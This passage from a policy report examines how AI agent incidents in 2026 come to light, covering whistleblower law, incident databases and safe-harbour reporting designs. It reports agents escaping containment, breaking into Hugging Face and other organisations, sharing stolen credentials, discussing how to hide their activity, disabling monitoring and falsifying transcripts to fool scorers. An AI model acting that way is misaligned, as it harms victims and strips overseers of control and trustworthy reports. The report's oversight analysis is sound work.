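### People inside the companies

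Employees can fill some of the gaps in that last column. Logs could not have revealed the dispute within OpenAI over widening its investigation, and nobody outside would have known to ask about it. But readers cannot judge an anonymous source's motives or see the messages behind the claim. Reuters had several sources, which makes a simple mistake less likely, though they may all have been on the same side of the dispute.

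California's SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

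The act's protection is valuable but narrow. An engineer outside the safety team may not qualify, and an escape that threatens nobody's life may not be serious enough. The act does not protect people who go to a journalist or to METR. Someone who leaked the wiki incident to Reuters would probably have had to rely on staying anonymous.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would go further. It would cover current and former employees and contractors across the AI industry who report to federal officials, Congress or their own managers. It would protect them for reporting a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the failure broke no law. A worker who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. But Congress had not passed the bill, and it would not protect leaks to the press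 either.

The EU's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They can protect people who go public, for example if the authorities failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

Confidentiality agreements discourage people whom these laws do not clearly protect from speaking out. In 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the promise. Ordinary confidentiality duties remain, and they cover most of what an investigator would want to know. They limit what the researchers who left Anthropic and Google for METR can share about their old employers. But these researchers still know what sort of records a developer keeps, which helps them ask better questions.

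OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company accused them of a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

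The public evidence is not enough to establish who is right. Outsiders would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar cases, because a company can legitimately dismiss people for mishandling secrets but can also use that charge against employees whose candour is unwelcome. Even if the company's account is correct, other employees may now hesitate to answer outside investigators' questions. If Korbak's account is correct, SB 53 might still offer little help, because METR is not among the recipients it lists.

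### Legal risks for outside researchers

Von Arx's team mostly read public pages, which is legally fairly safe in the United States. The main federal computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access without authorisation. In a 2022 case about the company hiQ copying public LinkedIn profiles, a federal appeals court found that collecting data open to everyone probably does not break this law. But hiQ later lost for breaching LinkedIn's user agreement and accepted a $500,000 judgment.

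The legal risk rises quickly when researchers do more than read. OpenAI's agents posted stolen credentials on their internal message board. If agents did the same on a public site, a researcher who tried a password to see whether it worked could be committing a crime. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting. The policy also concerns security flaws, and it's unclear how well it applies to a study of why an agent misbehaves.

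A developer's terms may also forbid the prompts that researchers need to test a released model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that these terms and the threat of account suspension discourage safety research. It proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow rules on disclosing flaws, or suspend their accounts. Hundreds of researchers supported the idea in an open letter. Developers could also help with the obstacle that Hugging Face met by giving verified investigators access to models that can analyse attack code.

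A developer that has stopped disclosing incidents could also withdraw a voluntary safe harbour for researchers, so one set in law would last longer. It would need limits, such as a ban on copying personal data or damaging systems, so that criminals could not use it by posing as researchers.

Even a weak legal claim can be expensive to answer. In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had used X's data to study hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism, but the group had spent months defending itself. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profit critics, including the Midas Project, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was behind their campaigns. Small research groups have few lawyers, so lawsuits and subpoenas may deter them even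 when they have done nothing wrong.

### A right to data

A safe harbour protects researchers but does not give them records. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is a possible model for providing access. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualified researchers access to public data, such as posts and view counts. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data.

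A legal right to data has some force, but companies can resist it for years. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. It fined X that December, partly for obstructing researchers, including by forbidding them to collect public data themselves. The rules for requesting internal data took effect only in October 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms first had to comply with the act.

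For AI incidents, a similar right would work best with routine data, such as monthly counts of escapes or a random sample of flagged transcripts. It would be a slow way to investigate a particular event, because under Article 40 a researcher has to describe the data needed, and a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would reveal trade secrets or create a security risk. AI developers would probably raise both objections to sharing transcripts. Article 40 does not cover a developer's internal tests, so the EU would need a new rule to include them.

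### Incidents that leave no outside trace

Outsiders are least likely to discover an incident that stays on the developer's network. The public knows about the July attack on OpenAI's own systems mainly because the company described it at a security conference, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported. An agent that switches off its monitoring, or falsifies its transcript to fool a scorer, may never touch a machine that anyone else controls. Outsiders would then learn of the incident only if the developer disclosed it, an authority demanded the records, or an employee spoke up.

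Break-ins to another organisation's systems can also go unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins on 30 July, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the targeted companies had noticed them until that week. The earliest dated from April. PBS reported that two of the three organisations said they had not previously detected the activity. Their logs may have contained evidence, but nobody had a reason to look, and many organisations delete old logs to save space.

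Other incidents leave a trace that outsiders can't connect to a developer. A website owner who finds strange edits may delete them as spam, as DseWiki's moderator began to do in early June. The agents there were unusually easy to identify because so many put OpenAI's name in their own names and they posted on a site that kept a public history. But they also discussed how to hide their activity and the origin of their connections. Agents that did this well could break into a company's systems without leaving anything that the victim, or a volunteer searching the web, could recognise.

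## Incident databases

The main incident databases rely on news coverage and other published sources, so they will rarely include an incident that leaves no trace outside the developer. They collect published accounts so that people can compare them. Collecting them could matter more if developers disclosed less, because the remaining evidence would come piecemeal from victims, courts and reporters.

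### How the main databases work

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, court filing or company statement. An editor decides whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing entry, then writes a short summary. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to check that a specific event happened, that an AI system contributed to it, that it harmed or nearly harmed someone, and that at least one source supports the account. Editors do not investigate whether the source is right, so many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

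The AI Incident Database depends heavily on its lead editor, Daniel Atherton. According to the database, he has added 902 incidents, more than half of the total.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automated. A news service supplies groups of articles about events involving AI. AI models then decide whether each event is an incident, a hazard or neither, and write its title and summary. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The same page gives the average number of new incidents and hazards as about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, so the monitor's totals are best treated as approximate.

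The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository has a wider scope. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes the repository's emphasis on job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses AI models to sort AIID's entries by type of risk, cause and severity, and doesn't collect incidents itself.

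| Database | Main source | Who classifies entries | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions and editors' searches | Editors | About 1,600 incidents, July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | News articles | AI models | More than 17,000 incidents and hazards, September 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Press reports and other public sources | People | 1,009 incidents and 411 other issues, September 2024 |
| MIT tracker | AIID | AI models | 1,600 incidents |

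These totals are not comparable. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled the first three databases, removed events in which AI had not caused harm, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, with 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC together and another 6,129 from the OECD monitor.

### How good the records are

The databases cover some places much better than others. The United States accounted for 46.9% of the AIAAIC entries that *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined, and China for 5.9%. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that AIID's reports came almost exclusively from English-language media, and that the database included only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the press.

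An editor's choice of what to search for can also change how many incidents a database adds. AIID added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 in the next three months, an increase of more than a third. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the second batch includes results from a deliberate search for older cases in Kosovo, prompted by manipulated videos around an election there. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, compared with 11 in the category covering AI agents and cybersecurity. The search preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but it doesn't show whether incidents were becoming more common.

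Many entries lack basic facts. Allmendinger and colleagues could find out when the harm began for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. Of the 3,828 entries on malicious use of AI, 1,706 list no organisation as the system's supplier or operator, so an investigator would struggle to decide whom to question.

Incidents are also hard to classify consistently. In a small study reported in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten AIID incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm scored only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Several of the eight AI models tested matched or beat this low score when compared with the experts' final, agreed ratings. The models had more trouble deciding which risk level of the EU's AI Act applied, and four did worse than chance. After MIT rewrote the instructions, the best model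 matched the experts on every measure, but MIT had tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents. The tracker is useful for finding similar cases, but its severity ratings are too uncertain to support fine comparisons.

### The Hugging Face attack in two databases

The July attack on Hugging Face is a good test of these records because investigators later established much about it. No database could have named the developer in the first five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

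The AI Incident Database entry dates the incident to 11 July, which its editors inferred from Hugging Face's account. OpenAI's later timeline supports that date. As more information came out, the editors added notes, including that the agents had created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack and had tried to read Hugging Face's private Slack messages. In these respects the entry is accurate and more detailed than many news stories.

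The entry is less reliable on why the attack happened. Its summary says that the models allegedly "accessed test solutions", so a reader would assume that they broke in to get the answers, an explanation that METR and Redwood Research rejected. The timeline also begins in early July, whereas OpenAI traced the agents' use of its internal server as a message board back to May.

The OECD monitor's entry has more serious problems. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) states that "no customer data was stolen", although KQED reported in July that this was still unclear. The only model it names is GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents that METR and Redwood studied.

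The OECD's procedure makes such errors hard to correct. The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that the monitor is likely to misclassify later articles as separate events. OpenAI's technical report and the independent investigation both came out 36 days after the date of this entry. A database that works this way can include the first reports of an incident but leave out later ones that explain it.

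### Crashes that companies must report

A government can avoid relying on the press by ordering companies to file reports. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, did this in June 2021 with its Standing General Order, which it sent to more than 100 carmakers and operators. The order covers automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control the car's speed while a human supervises. Companies had to report a driver-assistance crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash was serious, for example because someone went to hospital or an airbag inflated. For automated driving, they also had to report much less serious crashes.

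Each report gives the time and place, the road and weather conditions, the car's speed, any injuries and a written account of the crash. NHTSA publishes the data, but companies can ask it to withhold, as confidential business information, three items that an investigator would particularly want: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account. In 2025 Tesla withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes, while the public could read those of its competitor Waymo.

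An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and minor crashes of automated vehicles had to be reported only if the property damage exceeded $1,000. These changes reduced paperwork, but a fall in reports after that date would not prove that the cars had become safer.

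Raw totals were misleading even before the amendment. In the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes that involved driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. But Tesla had a very large number of cars with driver assistance on the road, and those cars sent it crash data automatically. Some other carmakers learned of a crash only if a customer complained. The order does not require companies to report how far their cars travel, so no one can tell from NHTSA's data which company has the higher crash rate. A company with 60 crashes in 30 million miles would have one-fifth the crash rate of a company with 10 crashes in a million miles.

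Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a rising count of AI incidents could mean that systems have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that people are reporting more of what goes wrong. They suggest estimating harm and use separately, and drawing no conclusion when the evidence for either is too weak.

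In their own example, the number of entries was a poor guide to the number of harmful conversations. They searched AIID for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. The search found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were broader accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Almost all of the estimated conversations must come from the broader accounts.

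A mandatory database for AI agents would therefore need to record the number of runs, the number of escapes and the type of task. Someone would also need to check the reports. Cruise filed reports under NHTSA's order that omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA could fine Cruise for that omission, whereas AIID has no power over a company that misleads a journalist.

### What a collection can reveal

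The best argument for databases is that they can show patterns that no single company's account would reveal. The Gemini break-ins happened during a test with Irregular in which the model had internet access by mistake. An AI Incident Database entry describes an Anthropic model that scanned about 9,000 internet targets and compromised a real company's application, also during a test with Irregular. Either case alone might look like one developer's bad luck, but together they suggest that other developers should check how their contractors isolate tests. Developers could do this without knowing why either model behaved as it did.

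Including near misses would make such patterns easier to find. Hoefer argues that they can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. A shared collection could also help officials tell new kinds of failure from those that ordinary cybersecurity practice can already handle.

Researchers can also use databases to check companies' statements. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved told investors before and after each one. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk in either period. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases. This suggests that Anthropic's planned stock market listing may add less to the public record than one might hope, although most of these incidents were probably too small to matter to investors.

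A database also preserves evidence after news coverage ends. AIID's editors keep the full text of each source and add later lawsuits, official findings and corrections to the original entry. If a developer took down its page of disclosed incidents, AIID would still have any copies that people had submitted before then.

### Reporting beyond the largest developers

Most proposals for AI incident reporting focus on a few companies that train the most powerful models. Matias and Zhang think this is a mistake. They want the criteria in New York's RAISE Act to account for how independently an agent acts, what tools it has and where people use it.

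The number of agents in use supports Matias and Zhang's argument. They write that by early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Meta's agent system, Muse, gained more than four million users soon after its release in September.

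If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without sending the developer a record, so even an honest developer could not report most incidents involving these copies. Matias and Zhang want a wider reporting duty that would cover the whole supply chain, including companies that host models, build products with them or use those products.

An incident database that accepts reports from several parties would make reporting less dependent on any one developer's willingness to disclose. If an agent deleted a hospital's files, the hospital and the firm that sold it the agent could both describe what happened. But their reports might be hard to combine, because there are no standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents. The firm might also blame the model to protect its own product. Matias and Zhang recommend common standards, rules on conflicts of interest, and shared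 infrastructure to make reporting cheaper.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving certain results, can give it an incentive to mislead its testers and anyone who investigates an incident, and there is no reliable way to minimise this. Reports from many companies would be less useful if they all relied on an agent's own explanation of its actions. Server logs and accounts from people who saw the effects would provide some protection.

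### Why a database cannot establish cause

Editors of an incident database can record an investigator's finding about what caused an incident, but they cannot establish the cause from press reports. Ezell and colleagues describe an AIID method that assigns technical causes from public information. In one case, where a chatbot insulted minority groups, the assigned cause was "distributional bias". The label may be right, but nobody could confirm it without examining the training data or the model. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes and technical details is unavoidable.

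Collecting more incidents would not fully solve this. Suppose eight of ten break-ins happened during tests with a misconfigured network. Misconfiguration might be the cause, or most tests might have the same fault and pass without incident. To tell the difference, researchers would need records of the uneventful tests, which no incident database holds. Developers have these records, so they could make the comparison or let an investigator do it.

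### If developers stop disclosing

A press-based database would keep growing if developers stopped disclosing, because many of its entries do not rely on developers' disclosures. The largest group in the AI Incident Database's May–July batch was 27 entries on scams and impersonation, which come to light when victims complain or the police investigate. Robotaxi crashes and fabricated legal citations would also still be reported, since they happen in public or in court.

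The public would no longer learn of most incidents during training and testing. Already, only 2% of AIID's incidents happened before deployment, by MIT's classification, partly because AIID generally excludes errors that stay inside a test and have no wider consequences. It would probably exclude a case in which an agent switched off its developer's monitoring without harming anyone, although the developer could report it to federal agencies as a control incident.

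If developers stop disclosing incidents, a chart of recorded agent incidents could show a sharp fall that looks like good news. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a lack of records is not evidence that nothing happened, but someone copying the chart into a presentation could easily leave that warning out.

Databases that record who first made each incident public could make it easier to notice when developers stop disclosing. If developers' reports stopped while victims and journalists kept finding new cases, the records would show it. But if nobody found new cases, the database would look the same as if incidents had stopped.

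## Does the threat of blame make developers say less?

According to Gold, the Super Intelligence Force took its first action in October 2026 in response to Anthropic's report of its model's visa applications. Within a week the FTC had demanded documents from Anthropic, though also from OpenAI. Another developer could reasonably conclude that candour had brought Anthropic trouble, or that hiding the applications would have brought it more if somebody had found out.

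### Two arguments about candour

The case for going easy on developers that report incidents has three premises:

1. A candid report creates legal risk, because it tells plaintiffs and prosecutors what the company knew and when.
2. Legal risk makes companies less candid.
3. The lost candour does more harm to safety than punishment does good.

The third and most ambitious premise is that punishing a developer may make it and its rivals more careful, but a frank account of a failure lets every developer fix the same fault. In August, METR and Redwood Research had a related worry that a harsh report might deter companies from inviting investigators again.

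The opposing argument is that voluntary reporting without penalties mostly produces reports of minor incidents. Companies gain some goodwill from each report, but disclosing a serious incident hurts them more than disclosing a minor one, so they report the minor incidents and withhold the worst. Promising not to fine them may not change this, because they may be more afraid of losing customers.

The two arguments are compatible. Fear of punishment could suppress reports while a purely voluntary scheme also missed the worst cases.

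### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too low while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline shared the warning only with its own staff. Six weeks later a TWA flight made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a safety reporting scheme in 1975. The scheme received no reports in six months, according to a former director of its successor, in an account published by AOPA, a pilots' association. The pilots' union had told the FAA that the reports could not go to the FAA itself. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting reports in 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

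The system gives pilots two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, in enforcement, according to the regulation that NASA (2016) quotes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot meets four conditions. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists them:

- The violation was inadvertent.
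- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot became aware of it or should have.

NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, return the part of the form that carries the pilot's name, and destroy the original. They also alert whoever can fix the problem. After one report, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that crews could misread in bad weather. The system had issued 7,436 such alerts by the end of 2023.

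Reports averaged about 400 a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. The jump from zero to 400 is good evidence that pilots would not confide in their regulator. It does not show how much the immunity mattered, because the FAA also strengthened the immunity when NASA took over, according to the former director. The later growth is even weaker evidence, because the number of reports depends heavily on how much people fly. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference page for aviation professionals, advises caution about any statistical claim based only on the number of reports.

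Denmark went further in 2001. It required air traffic controllers to report incidents and made it an offence not to, but it kept their reports confidential and protected them from punishment for what they reported. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of the new system, up from about 15 the year before. Most of the increase concerned lesser events, but reports of aircraft coming too close together also rose, from about 15 to between 40 and 50. That is a large increase in reports of serious events, but Denmark introduced the protection and the penalty together, so it can't be attributed to the protection alone.

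These schemes would work poorly for AI companies. A pilot reports her own error to protect her licence, but a developer would be reporting on a product, and a regulator's waiver would not stop a victim from suing. Removing the developer's name would not help much, since only a handful of companies train the most powerful models and a description of the test might reveal which one was involved. The American system also excludes accidents and crimes, so it was not meant for an event as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

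Confidential reporting might work better for a developer's staff. An OpenAI engineer who saw agents using a message board in May could have reported it to an outside body that had no power to punish anyone. The body would need to be careful about what it disclosed, because if only five people knew about the board, OpenAI might guess who had reported it.

### Hospitals that analyse their own errors

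Medicine is a closer comparison because hospitals, like developers, are organisations that can be sued. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a US hospital can send its analysis of an error to a federally listed patient safety organisation. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain that analysis, but they can still obtain the patient's medical record.

There is little evidence that legal privilege has made hospitals more candid. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general reported that hospitals' internal systems had captured only about 14% of the harm to a sample of Medicare patients in October 2008. The first patient safety organisations were just starting then, but nearly every state already protected hospitals' internal reviews in some way. Staff often had not recognised the event as something to report, which legal privilege cannot fix. AI companies probably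 have the same problem. In June, for example, responders saw no need to stop OpenAI's test.

By 2019 more than half of the general hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. But hospitals would probably value the legal protection this gives them whether or not it changed what they wrote.

Other evidence from medicine casts doubt on the idea that candour increases legal risk. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began admitting its errors to patients, apologising and offering compensation. Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. Still, lawsuits did not surge after the hospitals became more open. A developer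 could do the same for a victim such as Hugging Face, but it would be harder after an incident with thousands of victims.

### Lawyers and cyberattacks

The most relevant evidence comes from companies that let lawyers run the investigation after a cyberattack. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022 for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023).

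None of the 23 lawyers whose answers were counted always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". When investigators did write a report, lawyers edited it closely, and one lawyer's instructions included "no adjectives, no adverbs".

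Several lawyers linked this to court rulings such as the one that forced Capital One to hand over its report in 2020. One said that about 75% of their investigations produced written reports before the ruling, and that at least 75% now did not. Lawyers still give this kind of advice. *Privilege Under Fire*, a page on the website of the US law firm Baker Donelson, warns that an unprotected forensic report can become a "roadmap for plaintiffs".

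Lawyers also discouraged written recommendations because a client that ignored one might look negligent after the next attack. But investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that spoken recommendations get lost when staff leave, and that security teams struggle to get funding for changes nobody has written down.

This strongly supports the claim that legal risk reduces candour, but the interviews also support the rival argument. Lawyers were more likely to request a report if the company's security had been good, and less likely if it had been very poor or if a lawsuit was likely. One lawyer would commission a full report only when the breach had affected nobody. The worst failures were therefore the least likely to be explained in writing.

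Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are or what causes them. Some interviewees thought law firms exaggerated the importance of privilege to keep control of the work. AI developers also have a reason to investigate that most hacked companies lack, because they need to understand a model's behaviour to sell the next one. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack was detailed, but it left out information about people's decisions that a lawyer would have wanted to remove.

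### What happens when reporting is compulsory

If voluntary schemes miss the worst cases, the obvious remedy is a legal duty to report. Measuring how many companies comply is hard because nobody has a full count of the incidents they should have reported.

The EU's data protection law offers indirect evidence. Since May 2018 it has required organisations to notify regulators of most personal data breaches within 72 hours. By January 2021, according to the law firm DLA Piper, Dutch regulators had received 66,527 notifications and Italian regulators 3,460. Italy has more than three times as many people, so the Dutch rate per head was more than 60 times the Italian one. Some Dutch organisations may report trivial breaches, and the Netherlands had its own reporting law from 2016, but Italian organisations can hardly have had so few breaches. Companies under the same legal duty evidently behave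 very differently depending on what they expect to happen if they ignore it.

Companies sometimes hide serious breaches. Hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers in 2016. Uber paid them $100,000 to keep quiet and, despite state notification laws, told the public only a year later, under a new chief executive. It paid US states $148 million to settle, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing the FTC, which was investigating an earlier breach at the time of the theft.

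Short and Toffel (2008) tested immunity and enforcement more directly by studying companies that confessed environmental violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Companies were more likely to confess if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if the law gave them immunity for violations they disclosed. The study is probably a better guide to developers' behaviour than the pilots are, because the companies were reporting on themselves and had something to lose. Its results suggest that immunity works best when companies think it is risky to stay silent.

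### A developer decides whether to report

Suppose an agent breaks into a small company's server and nobody outside the developer notices. If the incident became public, it would cost the developer $10 million, with $7 million in regulatory fines and the rest in legal claims and lost sales. If the developer stays silent, there is a 10% chance that somebody finds out, in which case it would pay the same $10 million plus a penalty for concealment.

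The maximum penalty for failing to report under California's SB 53 is $1 million. With that penalty, the expected cost of silence is 10% of $11 million, or $1.1 million. A developer that cared only about money would say nothing. The table shows how other rules change the choice. "Safe harbour" means the developer pays no fines if it reports.

| Chance of discovery | Penalty for concealment | Safe harbour? | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
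|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | No | $10 million | $1.1 million | Silence |
| 10% | $1 million | Yes | $3 million | $1.1 million | Silence |
| 10% | $30 million | No | $10 million | $4 million | Silence |
| 10% | $30 million | Yes | $3 million | $4 million | Reporting |
| 30% | $1 million | Yes | $3 million | $3.3 million | Reporting |

In this example, the safe harbour and the larger penalty together leave the developer better off reporting than staying silent, but neither is enough alone. The safe harbour also works with the small penalty if discovery becomes more likely, for example because employees who speak up have legal protection or outside researchers search for traces of agents.

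Now suppose the incident would cost $200 million, and that a safe harbour would save only $10 million of it because most of the loss comes from lawsuits and departing customers. Reporting would cost $190 million, while silence would cost 10% of $230 million, or $23 million, even with the larger penalty. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed $1.7 billion to make reporting cheaper. This illustrates the rival argument that a safe harbour with a fixed penalty can produce many reports of small incidents but no reports of the worst ones.

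But a serious incident often has a victim who will notice it. If the chance of discovery were 90%, silence would cost the developer an expected $207 million, so it would report. The greatest danger is a serious incident that leaves no trace outside the developer, such as an agent disabling its developer's monitoring.

Real developers weigh more than the expected harm to themselves when they decide what to disclose. Many of their staff care about safety, and if a company hides an incident, someone who disagrees may leak it. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach even though the government had apparently not noticed it. But a rule should also work for a developer that has decided to say less.

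### Designs that combine protection and pressure

Besides pilot safe harbours, GovAI wants developers to plan how to fix the failures they report, and someone to check that they have fixed them. Without that check, a company could report the same fault repeatedly and avoid punishment each time.

In a cybersecurity memo dated 7 December 2026, the White House gave US agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports and asked them to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring, according to Stan (2026) in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*. Companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report.

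The memo may do little for reports about a developer's own agents. It follows a November task force recommendation that, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), was about companies affected by AI-driven attacks. Agencies can relax how they enforce their own rules, but a memo cannot stop a victim or a state attorney general from suing.

Congress can offer stronger protection. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, a 2015 law shields companies that share information about cyberattacks with the government, and 35 industry groups wanted Congress to extend it. Stan says the protections had already lapsed in January, but on 8 December Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, still described the law's expiry as a possibility.

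The administration had taken a tougher line in October, when it embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). That position does not have to conflict with the memo, because immunity is worth more to a company that would otherwise face a heavy penalty. A safe harbour may therefore work better alongside strict liability than without it.

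Another design separates fact-finding from enforcement. US law already keeps the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of damages suits. Schwarcz and colleagues similarly propose keeping a company's investigation of a cyberattack confidential, whether or not a lawyer runs it, while requiring the company to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. For AI, transcripts and server logs could remain open to regulators and courts, as medical records are, while engineers' written explanations of what went wrong would be protected. This is better than protecting everything, because a developer could not make a damaging transcript inadmissible by attaching it to a report.

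Immunity could also lapse if a developer reported after a deadline or concealed something, for example by deleting records or leaving out a transcript it knew was important. Cruise would have failed such a test because it left the dragging out of its crash reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* pairs safe harbours with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they report in good faith. A company would then have something to lose even if nobody ever discovered a particular incident, but only if somebody could judge its good faith.

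The last design makes silence worse for the developer than the incident itself. SB 53's maximum penalty is far too small for this, as were Cruise's fines. A penalty linked to the developer's revenue or to the size of the harm would be a stronger deterrent. But a heavy penalty that applied only to known incidents would give developers a reason not to look for them. The aviation rule partly avoids this, because the pilot's 10 days to report can start when she *should* have become aware of the violation. A law for AI could similarly require developers to monitor their agents, and treat a failure to monitor as seriously as a failure to report.

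### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Whether a safe harbour has worked can be judged by the share of known incidents that a developer reports at each level of severity. A rise in the total number of reports would not be enough, because developers might be reporting trivial events to look cooperative. Counting the known incidents requires access to the company's internal records. An outside team with that access could take a random sample of incidents from before and after the safe harbour began and check how many the developer had reported.

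Suppose the developer reported 40 of 100 sampled incidents before and 70 after. If the reported share of serious incidents rose as much as the share of minor ones, the threat of blame was probably suppressing important information. If nearly all the increase came from minor incidents, the rival argument would look stronger. The team should also compare the reports with internal messages, because a developer could report every incident and still leave out the warnings its managers received.

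New York's and Illinois's reporting laws take effect in January 2027, just as federal agencies begin to ease liability, so either could cause a change in developers' behaviour that year. A pilot could help separate the two causes by offering protection for some types of incident first and others six months later. With so few developers, even a careful pilot might detect only a large effect.

It would take longer to find out whether candour improves safety more than punishment does. Researchers would have to track particular faults, such as agents reaching the internet from a supposedly closed test, and see whether other developers fixed them after a protected report or only after a fine.

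## Which records must exist, and who could read them

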